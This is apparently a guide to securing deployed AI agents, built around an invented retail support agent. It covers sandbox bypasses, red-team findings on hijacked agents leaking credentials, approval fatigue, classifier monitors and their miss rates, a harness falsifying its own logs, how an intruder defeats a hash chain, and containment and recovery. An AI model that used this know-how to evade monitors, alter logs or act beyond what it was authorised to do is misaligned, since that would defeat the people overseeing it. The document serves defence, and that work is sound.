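INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's list of known vulnerabilities, describes a bug in the runtime underlying Claude Code's sandbox. If a policy named no allowed domains, the runtime did not properly enforce the network restriction. An operator who chose this strictest setting could therefore have had a weaker boundary than one who approved a single site. The entry rates the bug low severity, and Anthropic has patched it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* counts it as one of two recent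 bypasses of Claude Code's network sandbox and reports a researcher's complaint that Anthropic had fixed a flaw without announcing it.

Anthropic also cites the Cowork upload as a failure of custom code, but the example fits that lesson less well. The proxy applied its allowlist correctly, and a proxy with 20 years of testing would have passed the same files under the same list. The mistake was in the policy, and a mature product can't supply the right policy because it depends on what the particular agent has to do. It makes sense to use well-tested software for enforcement wherever possible, and to spend the review time saved on the allowlist, the mounted folders and the order of events at startup.

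### Four failures that NVIDIA's testers kept finding

NVIDIA's red team spent six months attacking agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. Most of them took requests through a chat system. When an agent proved exploitable, the testers typically found some of the same four failures, whichever framework its developers had used:

- **No access control on the agent.** Some agents held one employee's credentials but took requests from anyone on the internal network, which made them confused deputies for the whole company. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack.
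- **Tools that can run any code.** A list of approved commands gave limited protection, because ordinary ones such as running tests or installing a package will execute whatever code the tests or the package contain.
- **No egress control.** An attacker could send data straight out, or open a direct connection to the environment and work there without the agent.
- **Secrets in plain text.** The testers could often collect an agent's credentials and use them elsewhere.

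Sandboxing, even in a perfect VM, does not stop an agent from acting for the wrong person if the agent accepts that person's requests.

The testers report that egress control removed their direct connection, so they had to do everything through the agent. They had to restart sessions when it began refusing and get past filters on its output, which made their work slower and less reliable. They still obtained secrets, because the agent could read credentials in its own environment and gave them to the testers in its chat replies. An egress rule can't block this route without also stopping the agent from answering.

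### Confining the support agent

The invented support agent has the same kind of route because it replies to strangers, but it is otherwise easy to confine. It needs no shell, so the retailer can omit it. Each of the day's 400 emails can have its own temporary container, with a new one starting about every four minutes. The container holds the email and a read-only copy of the returns policy. Its only network connection goes to the harness, which runs elsewhere and keeps the credentials for the order, payment and mail systems.

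Suppose a customer's photo of a broken kettle exploits a bug in the software that reads images, and the sender takes control of the container. On an ordinary server, the intruder might read the payment key, move on to the retailer's other computers, or install something that waits for the next customer's email. Here the container holds no key and can't reach those computers, and the retailer deletes it after handling the email. The intruder can still send tool calls to the harness, but the harness enforces the rules on those calls outside the container, so they still apply. AWS's *Design principles* gives the general rule: "The agent itself is not a trust boundary."

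The retailer would lose much of this protection if the container could contact the mail provider directly. The provider's address might also accept bulk mailings or changes to forwarding rules, and an attacker could open an account there, as happened with Cowork. It is safer for the harness to offer a single function that replies to the matched customer.

None of this stops the false refund claims and fraudulent links described earlier, because the agent has permission to issue refunds and send replies. With a limit of $2,000 a day, three weeks of undetected false refunds could cost up to $42,000, whether the agent runs in a process sandbox or a VM. To reduce that loss, the retailer would have to lower the limit, detect the fraud sooner or require approval for some refunds.

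## Choosing which actions wait for approval

An approval gate holds an action until a person or a separate checker decides on it. It improves on permissions alone only where a fixed rule would give the wrong answer too often. Suppose a customer of the invented retailer wants to return a $180 mixer 40 days after delivery. The returns policy allows 30 days, but she was in hospital. A rule could reject every late return or accept every one, and the retailer wants neither. A person can read her email and decide. OpenAI divides the work similarly. Policy at the payment system enforces the business rules, and approval resolves ambiguity.

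The limits described earlier still apply after an approval, so a careless approver can't authorise a refund above $500. People also don't need to review actions that a rule can settle. For example, a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order is always wrong, so the payment system should reject it.

### Sorting the actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate in which deny rules block some actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. The gate sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. Novelty is a useful third test, because designers set thresholds from experience of ordinary cases. OpenAI, for example, recommends keeping a tool's newly added functions blocked until their owner has reviewed them.

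For each action, the retailer could ask:

1. Does the agent ever need to do this? If not, the harness should block it.
2. Can the retailer undo it completely, and soon enough to matter? If not, a person should approve it unless the possible loss is trivial.
3. How large is the effect, including repeats? Small refunds can add up, so the harness should also count them per customer.
4. Is the recipient, the tool or the pattern new? If so, the action should wait until staff have seen enough similar cases to write a rule.

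The table applies these questions to the support agent. It assumes that the retailer has added a tool for changing customer records.

| Action | Runs at once | Waits for a person | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | Up to $50, if it is the customer's first in 90 days | Above $50, a repeat refund, or a claim outside the returns policy | Above $500 or the price paid, or to another card |
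| Reply | Answers about the matched order | Complaints about injury or legal action | Links to other websites, or any address not on file |
| Record change | A note on the order | A new delivery address for an unshipped order | A new email address or payment card |

The size of an action's effect includes its effect on other controls that depend on the same record. For example, the agent sends replies only to the email address on file, so anyone who could change that address could then receive the customer's order details, even though the change looks small and easy to reverse.

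The gate on replies relies on a classifier to recognise complaints about injury, so it will miss some. The other gates are deterministic. If the gates send 24 actions a day (an invented number) to a member of staff, and each takes two minutes to check, the work takes 48 minutes a day. Checking every reply would take nearly seven hours.

OpenAI's checklist includes an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Those actions make up nearly everything a support agent does, so the agent would save little work if a person had to do every check. A rule in the payment system can check every refund instead, and it is also independent of the model.

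### What the approver needs to see

OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, rather than just the name of a familiar service. For the mixer, the effect is a $180 refund, the resource is the customer's order, and the destination is the card used for the purchase. The harness should take these facts from the order and payment systems, because a hijacked model could write a persuasive but false summary. It should also tie the approval to that exact refund, ask again if the amount changes, and not issue the refund if nobody answers.

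For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend making it clear whether an action is reversible, and letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If people can reject only single actions, a coding agent that is refused permission to delete a folder with one command might try another command.

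Many coding agents show the user much less when they ask for approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production are a single line containing a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

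Even an expert may be unable to tell from a command what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that cleans and rebuilds a project. It deletes temporary files in one folder but source code in another, depending on a file that it reads. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access and reports which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. An approving model then keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

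Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool damaged a file, and on 102 copies in which the tool was harmless. The approving model blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless copies without the report and in 1.0% with it. With the report, harmful outcomes in the dangerous tasks also fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. A human approver who saw only the command would lack the same information. The tests did not include an attacker who could detect the trial run and delay the damage, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness.

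### What a 93% approval rate proves

Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests become more frequent. The rate alone doesn't establish that, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% if 7% of the proposed actions were unwanted. It does show that the prompts were inefficient, since users saw about 14 of them for each one they rejected.

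Measuring an approver's attention requires planting a request that they should reject. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the company's research vendor changed one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

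This is much better evidence of fatigue, but it probably overstates how careless people are at work. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would account for some of the decline. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing the prompts.

According to the same announcement, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People evidently do refuse some requests, although they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

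People outside software also approve many of an agent's requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the seven. They did distinguish between actions, since 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip. Participants may have approved some of these actions because they wanted them.

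Another group in Yan's study first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They did worse, letting through about 60% of the excess actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. A retailer that labels most actions "ask" could have the same problem.

The best way to reduce the number of prompts is to decide in advance which actions are allowed. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84% because commands inside its boundary no longer needed approval. Users also avoid prompts in less safe ways. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, often one broad enough to allow almost any code. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a harness shouldn't treat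 them as a lasting preference.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that as users gain experience, they automatically approve all actions more often but also interrupt the agent more. Full automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions for new users to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for a long programming task, but it wouldn't work for a refund that the payment system completes in a second.

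### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code's auto mode handles each action:

1. Reading and searching files need no approval, and neither do actions covered by the user's narrow allow rules. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
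3. A fast classifier checks everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, it examines the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. After a final refusal, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. Three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in a person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. A hijacked agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and hostile text in a file doesn't reach the classifier directly.

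In Anthropic's original tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The 17% miss rate mentioned earlier is for overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. It comes from only 52 examples, so from sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

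The August 2026 announcement has newer figures, but they measure different things. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. On synthetic attacks developed with the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Neither result shows that the 17% has fallen, because clearly dangerous commands are easier to recognise than overeager ones. Anthropic published no new false-block rate with these results.

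Harder tests give much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of authorised ones. Wu and colleagues found that 62.7% of their hidden-damage tasks still ended in harm under auto mode. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so their result is better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's classifier. A retailer can't assume any of these rates will apply to its emails.

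Auto mode was first the default on three plans. It had nevertheless become the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12, 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Why most blocks are wrong

When harmful actions are rare, most blocks can be false alarms even if the false-block rate is low. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are overeager (an invented proportion). At Anthropic's original rates, auto mode blocks 83% of the 10, or about eight. It also blocks 0.4% of the other 9,990, or about 40. About eight of the 48 blocks, or one in six, are correct.

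The same calculation explains why Anthropic added the slower check, since the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones.

| | Overeager actions stopped | Benign actions blocked | Correct blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | About 9 | About 850 | 1 in 92 |
| Both stages | About 8 | About 40 | 1 in 6 |

The share of auto mode's blocks that are correct depends heavily on how common overeager actions are. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were overeager, auto mode would stop 83 of them and wrongly block about 40 other actions, so about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct.

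A classifier that is right about only one block in six may be acceptable if the agent can usually find another way to finish the job. If each blocked action went to a person instead, that person would review 48 actions rather than 10,000, and a sixth of them would deserve rejection rather than one in 1,000. A classifier may therefore be more useful for choosing which actions people review than for replacing the reviewers.

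About two of the ten overeager actions would still get through. Asking a person to approve whatever the classifier allows might not help much. In the experiment with paid testers, people rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. OpenAI holds that advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not occur automatically.

The support agent also lacks the evidence of authorisation that auto mode gets from a developer's messages, because its messages come from strangers, who may be attackers. The retailer's checker would have to compare each action with the retailer's returns policy instead of the sender's wishes.

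### Whether a person must always be involved

US officials disagreed about how closely people must supervise agents at a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, because of cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

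The two positions conflict only if being in the loop means approving each step. If it does, the experiments support Rojas, because people who approve a long series of routine actions miss much of what they are meant to catch. The experiments don't support removing people from rare, serious decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

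None of these experiments directly tested whether people review a few important requests much better than they review hundreds of routine ones, so this remains uncertain. The retailer could test its own staff by occasionally adding a fake refund request that they should reject, with the payment disabled. If staff approved most of the fakes, the retailer would have to rely on lower limits instead.

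## Logging what agents do and detecting trouble

When an agent issues a wrong refund, someone has to work out why. The agent may have misread an email, followed an instruction hidden in one, or obeyed an employee who wasn't authorized to request the refund. The investigator must rely mostly on the logs, which often show only that a valid account made a valid call.

### One refund, written out in full

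OpenAI recommends that an agent's log record at least the person behind the task, the agent and the task, the relevant context and policy, the tool action and its destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the result. In a November 2026 paper on auditing long-running agents, Shah and Kathrotia propose also recording where each input came from, how much the system trusts it, and a hash of its content. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if the data changes.

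This is a full record for the invented support agent's refund on the broken kettle:

| Question | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| When? | Entry 48,213, 3 November 2026, 14:02:11 |
| Who asked? | Customer C-20417, matched by sender address only |
| Which agent and task? | Support agent, model and harness versions; task: answer email 8841 under standing instructions, version 12 |
| Which inputs? | Email 8841 (untrusted, hash 5be1); order 77120 from the order system (trusted, hash c930) |
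| What did the model request? | Refund $38.00 on order 77120 to the card used for the purchase |
| What did the policy decide? | Allowed under refund policy, version 7. The order belongs to the customer, the price paid was $38, the day's total is $412 of $2,000, and a first refund in 90 days needs no approval |
| What happened? | The payment system returned $38.00, transaction P-55102 |
| Which entry came before? | Hash of entry 48,212 |

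The harness should write this record, because a model's own account of what it read or why it acted can be wrong. The harness should log the decision before it contacts the payment system and add the result afterwards. If it wrote everything at the end, a crash just after the refund went through could leave no record of it.

A log of an agent's payments needs to record the amount and the card. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a September 2026 draft standard for agent identity requires seven audit fields. These include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum without showing how much money moved or where it went.

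The full record lists what was in the context when the model requested the refund, but even that can't establish which input caused the request.

### What gateway, endpoint and harness logs miss

A gateway controls access to a service such as the payment system. Its log records which action the agent attempted and under what authority, but not the email that led the agent to attempt it.

An endpoint log records programs, files and network connections on the computer where the agent runs, but shows little about the purpose of that activity. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find agents that employees run without permission, compares an agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script and makes the same pattern of connections. They differ only in the remote service they connect to, so a rule based on behaviour alone must flag both or neither. A strong sandbox may also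 hide the agent entirely from endpoint software.

The harness log comes closest to explaining an action, since the harness handles the email, the model's output and the tool results. But the harness is then recording its own behaviour. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. It also found gaps that nobody had introduced deliberately. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the record lacked tool calls but looked complete.

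An investigator can find such gaps by comparing logs written by different systems. Suppose the payment system lists four refunds and the harness lists three. The agent may have acted outside its logged path, the harness may have lost an entry, or someone else may have used the agent's account. The comparison can also find refunds that the harness reported but the payment system never made. Matching entries reliably requires both systems to store a shared identifier, such as the transaction number.

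A missing log entry doesn't always prove wrongdoing. In one of Zhao's worked examples, a storage migration destroys an hour of approval records. An auditor can't tell whether a person approved an email sent in that hour, and should report the question as undecidable.

### What summaries and handovers lose

A model's context has a limited size, so on long tasks the harness replaces older material with a summary (compaction). Suppose a customer writes on Monday that she wants a replacement kettle, not a refund. By Thursday the thread is long, and the harness's summary omits her preference, so the agent refunds her. A log of tool calls would show a permitted refund and no sign of the error.

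Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. Extracting the constraints first and storing them separately preserved most of them. Shah and Kathrotia also report that when an agent merges its notes into long-term memory, it can keep a claim but drop the caveat about its source, so "the customer says she has free returns" can become "the customer has free returns". This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system.

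The proposed remedy is to write a record whenever material moves between the agent's context, its memory, its tools and any other agent that takes over part of the task. The record of a summary lists the constraints before and after summarising and links to the full original. The record of a handover lists the task, the sources of the material and the permissions passed on. An investigator can then trace a bad action back through the summary to the email that started it.

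Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. The full records revealed 98.3%, and showed which step was responsible in the same percentage of faulty runs. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the records showed the right step in only 48.3% of the faulty runs.

The method probably won't do as well in practice, because its designers also chose the faults it was tested on. None of the 120 normal runs caused a false alarm, but the true rate could still be about 2.5%, or ten false alarms a day for the support agent, which handles 400 emails a day. The records take little storage. They averaged 524 bytes, so ten per email would take about 2 MB a day, not counting the full text they point to.

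### Protecting the log

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence against it. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* reports one executive's suggestion that agents or the software coordinating them save their outputs to a plain text file at each stage. This helps with debugging, but the file is poor evidence if the agent can rewrite it. The harness should send each entry to separate, append-only storage that the agent has no permission to write to, meaning storage that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.

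A hash chain helps to expose changes if someone gets past those restrictions. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. Real hashes are much longer than the invented ones in this example.

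| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e₁ | Look up order 1001 | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁) = a41f |
| e₂ | Refund $480 on order 1002 | h₂ = H(a41f ‖ e₂) = 7c09 |
| e₃ | Reply to the customer | h₃ = H(7c09 ‖ e₃) = e2d8 |

Suppose an intruder deletes e₂. An auditor checking the log goes from e₁ to e₃ and computes H(a41f ‖ e₃). The result is, say, 93b5, which doesn't match the stored e2d8, so the auditor knows that someone has altered the log.

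An intruder who can also rewrite the hashes can replace e2d8 with 93b5, and the shortened chain will pass the check. Deleting only the newest entry, e₃, also leaves a valid chain. The usual defence is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, notes that the time between copies determines how much recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. It suggests that high-risk systems make a copy after every privileged action. The retailer could copy the latest hash after every refund.

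A hash chain can't show whether a log entry was true when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding harness and made the harness falsify its records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain passed its check every time. A separate log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsifications. It recorded the messages between the harness and the model, and the processes the harness started.

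In a further test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs found 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. The runs lasted at most seven minutes each, but the principle doesn't depend on their length. Zhao proves that if the audited party supplies the only records, no signature or hash chain on them can establish that every action complied. Reliable records of a single violation are still enough to establish noncompliance.

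### Recognising a compromised agent

A complete log helps only if someone notices trouble in it. A compromised agent makes valid calls, so a detector has to find something else unusual about them. Fixed rules look for patterns described in advance. A behavioural baseline models the agent's normal activity, and the detector flags departures from it. A decoy is a fake record or credential that nobody has a reason to use. In model-based review, another model reads and judges what the agent did.

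Detection rates from real deployments are scarce. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports on a system that OpenAI has used to monitor tens of millions of runs of its own coding agents over five months. The other figures in the table come from tests. The baseline figures are from *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025), which tried to identify agents with hidden malicious behaviour.

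| Method | Trouble found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General fixed rules on ordinary logs | Most attack sequences | 29.3% of normal runs |
| Fixed checks on Shah and Kathrotia's fuller records | 91.7% of planted faults | None in 120 normal runs |
| Behavioural baseline | 93% of malicious sessions | About 7% of normal sessions |
| Decoys | No published rate for agents | No published rate for agents |
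| OpenAI's model-based monitor | Every case that employees reported separately | Not published |

The rows measure different problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But the two results for fixed rules suggest that better records can greatly improve detection. Shah and Kathrotia attribute the 29.3% to logs that lacked approvals and timestamps, so the rules could do little more than flag risky types of action. At that rate, the support agent would cause about 117 false alarms a day.

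A baseline with a 7% false-alarm rate would raise about 28 false alarms a day, or more than 10,000 a year. Under the earlier assumptions, the retailer would suffer only one or two hijacks a year. Staff would soon stop investigating alarms properly. A baseline can still be useful for a few totals, such as refunds per day, where a person can check an alarm quickly. Detectors built for one agent's work may do better. *TraceAegis* (2025), which checks an agent's actions against constraints drawn from its normal runs, outperformed five general-purpose models on its own benchmark.

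Decoys should cause few false alarms, since ordinary work rarely touches them. Suppose the retailer hides 50 fake customers among its 50,000 records. A hijacked agent that copied records at random would have about a 60% chance of opening at least one decoy within 900 records, and about 98% within 3,600. However, an attacker who wanted one particular customer's address or made false refund claims would probably never open a decoy. A fake payment key in the agent's container would help detect credential theft, because any attempt to use the key would mean someone had copied it.

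OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, many of them from the company's deliberate tests. That is roughly seven a day, few enough for people to review. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level. Its miss rate is unknown, because comparing its alerts with employees' reports can't reveal problems that both missed. It also reviewed actions after they had happened, too late to stop something like a refund.

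An altered record can also mislead a model that reviews it. When Dai and colleagues asked three models whether someone had altered a record, two detected 49% of the alterations. The third detected 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37%. The retailer would therefore be wise to compare its harness log with the payment system's before asking a model to interpret either.

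### Exposure minutes and the 30-day baseline

Guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, proposes a measure called attack surface minutes. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes it as how long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. Counting starts when the weakness appears, whether or not anyone has used it.

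Suppose an update accidentally removes the retailer's check that a refund goes to the right customer. If a nightly scan finds the error and staff fix it the next morning, the agent might be exposed for 1,440 minutes. A continuous check that automatically suspended refunds might reduce this to two minutes. The measure is meant to inform decisions such as when to replace periodic scans with continuous monitoring.

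The retailer should multiply the number of minutes by the loss an attacker could cause per minute, as in the earlier formula for expected loss, because time alone doesn't measure harm.

The guidance also advises companies to start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. Help Net Security observes that those agents are running while the data comes in. At $2,000 a day, the retailer could lose $60,000 in false refunds before its baseline was ready. Permission limits give some protection from the first day. The retailer could lower the daily limit to $200 for the first month, which would cap the loss at $6,000, or build part of the baseline by running the agent on old emails with payments disabled.

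A baseline can also include the behaviour it is meant to detect. If someone is already making false claims during the 30 days, those refunds count as normal. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents change, and promotes the company's own monitoring service as a way to get them. Baselines do need to adapt, since a new model may behave differently, but a fraud that grows slowly may then become part of the baseline, so the fixed limits should not adapt.

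### The privacy cost

According to Help Net Security, the SANS and AWS guidance would put every prompt, tool call and response into storage that nobody can alter. For the support agent, the log would collect about 146,000 customer emails a year, along with the order details the agent looked up for each. This would make the log a second customer database, which an attacker might find easier to steal than the first.

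OpenAI advises companies to collect less, keeping the references and decisions they need to review an action and minimising or redacting sensitive content. But if the retailer never stores the email, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the model followed a hidden instruction or made a mistake.

The retailer can keep the two kinds of data for different periods. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the log encrypts sensitive content, and the chain covers only hashes of that content. The system can later erase the content but keep the entry, and the chain still passes its check. An ordinary hash only weakly protects short content, such as an email address, because anyone can hash a list of known addresses and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest hashes that require a secret key to compute.

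Erasing emails after 30 days would probably be too soon, because organisations took an average of 67 days to contain insider incidents. Ninety days might be a reasonable compromise for the retailer. If a customer disputed a refund after that, she could still supply her original email, and the retailer could check it against the stored hash to confirm that it was the one the agent read.

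## Stopping an agent, revoking its access and undoing its effects

Once someone notices that the invented support agent is paying false claims, the retailer has to stop the agent, cut off its access and repair what it changed. OpenAI divides incident response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn.

### Stopping the work and revoking the access

Switching an agent off does not necessarily end its access. Suppose the harness obtains a one-hour token for the order database at 1:50 pm, an intruder copies the token, and staff shut the agent down at 2:00. The database will accept the copy until 2:50 unless someone revokes the token. At one lookup a second, the intruder could open another 3,000 records in those 50 minutes. Blocking new tokens at the credential broker doesn't help, because the intruder already has one. Even revocation may not work at once, since some services check only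 a token's signature and expiry time and don't check with the issuer for revocation.

Work can also continue after staff revoke the credential used to start it. Suppose the support agent has reached its daily limit by sending the payment system 40 refund requests of $50 each to process overnight. The payment system checked the agent's credential when it accepted the requests. If staff revoke the credential that evening, the agent can't request any more refunds, but the $2,000 still goes out. OpenAI therefore treats stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations, and advises responders to check that they have also contained any work the agent passed on.

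### How much to stop

A responder can block one call, end one task, suspend one agent, or disable a tool for every agent that uses it. If a single email contains a hostile instruction, ending the task in which the agent read it may be enough. If an update has removed the refund tool's check that a refund goes to the right customer, every agent with that tool has the same fault, so the retailer should disable the tool. OpenAI recommends removing the narrowest risky capability so that other work can continue.

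The SANS and AWS guidance is less selective. According to Help Net Security, it calls for containment on four layers at once:

- revoke credentials and suspend sessions
- block outgoing traffic
- disable tools and freeze the agent's state
- restrict access to data and increase logging

Under the guidance, circuit breakers start this automatically when an agent crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. The reasoning is that an agent shown a warning will not stop to reconsider as a person would.

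A broad stop makes sense in the first minutes, when nobody knows the cause, and staff can narrow it later. But anyone can email the support agent, so an attacker could easily trigger a circuit breaker that suspended the whole service. OpenAI would limit automated responses to well-bounded actions that the organisation has approved in advance. After ten refunds in an hour (an invented threshold), the retailer might suspend only refunds and send later claims to staff. A false alarm would then delay a few refunds, but customers would still get replies.

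### Stopping halfway through a change

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. In a refund, for example, the payment system returns the money and then the harness marks the order as refunded. If someone stops the agent between these two steps, the order still looks unrefunded, and the next agent to read the customer's email may refund it again.

The retailer can have the harness finish both steps before it halts, which might take a second. It can also give each refund a unique number and have the payment system ignore any number it has already processed. This makes the refund idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. If the agent is doing serious damage, staff should stop it immediately and repair the unfinished change afterwards.

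Restarting an agent from a saved state creates a similar risk, because the agent may repeat a payment it made after the save. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prototype, ACRFence, that logs irreversible effects and uses the log when it restores an agent. The prototype depends on someone first identifying which effects are irreversible.

### Four ways to make effects recoverable

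Whether the retailer can repair the damage depends mostly on what it set up beforehand.

| Method | How it works | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snapshots | The system copies all the data at intervals, and staff can return to any copy | Restoring a copy also removes legitimate changes made since |
| Staged changes | A change waits before it takes effect, and staff can cancel it | Someone has to notice in time, and legitimate changes wait too |
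| Compensating actions | A second action offsets the first, such as cancelling an order | The second action can fail, or may not exist |
| Versioned storage | Each write keeps the previous version of the record | It uses more space, and a restored record may not match newer ones |

Restoring a snapshot reverses everyone's work, including the user's. Replit, a service for building software with AI, says in documentation quoted by The Stack that a rollback reverses the user's own edits, any database changes and the conversation with the AI. Some undo functions reverse too little. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) cites a user of the coding agent Kilo Code who found that its "revert" function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

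Of these methods, only compensating actions can work on a change another company has already accepted. In 1987 the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a long job made up of separate transactions, each with a compensating action that runs only if the job fails partway. Several recent agent systems use the idea. When a step fails, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) first retries it if the error looks temporary, then prompts the model for an alternative. If neither works, it goes through the log and reverses completed actions, starting with those that depend on others. If the support agent had created a replacement order and booked a courier for it, the system would cancel the courier before the order. If a cancellation fails, the system reports an error and someone has to deal with it.

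Compensation is harder when several agents change the same data. Suppose one agent gives a customer $50 of store credit by mistake, and another accepts that credit as payment before anyone notices. Removing the credit would then leave the order partly unpaid. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists such conflicts as an open problem. Its design classifies actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for non-compensable ones.

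### Hourly snapshots and a deletion found after three hours

Suppose the retailer also has an agent that merges duplicate customer records. The retailer takes a snapshot of the database at the start of every hour. At 10:40 am the agent wrongly deletes 3,000 of the 50,000 records. Staff discover this at 1:40 pm, and in the meantime they have been editing about 30 records an hour (the numbers are invented).

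The snapshots from 11:00, noon and 1:00 already lack the 3,000 records, so staff have to use the one from 10:00. Restoring the whole database to that point would discard three hours and 40 minutes of edits, about 110 in all. If staff instead copy only the missing records into the live database, they lose just the edits made to those records between 10:00 and 10:40, probably one or two, and any new records that the agent deleted before a snapshot captured them. They must still deal with the effects of the gap, such as customers who opened a second account because the first had disappeared.

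If the retailer had kept only the last three snapshots, it would have had no good copy. Snapshots therefore have to be kept for longer than it takes to discover a problem. *Backups*, a help page from the software and database host Railway, describes a typical schedule that keeps daily copies for six days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. On the monthly schedule, the oldest remaining copy is between 60 and 89 days old. If a deletion is discovered after 67 days, the average time organisations took to contain an insider incident, the deleted data might be missing from every copy.

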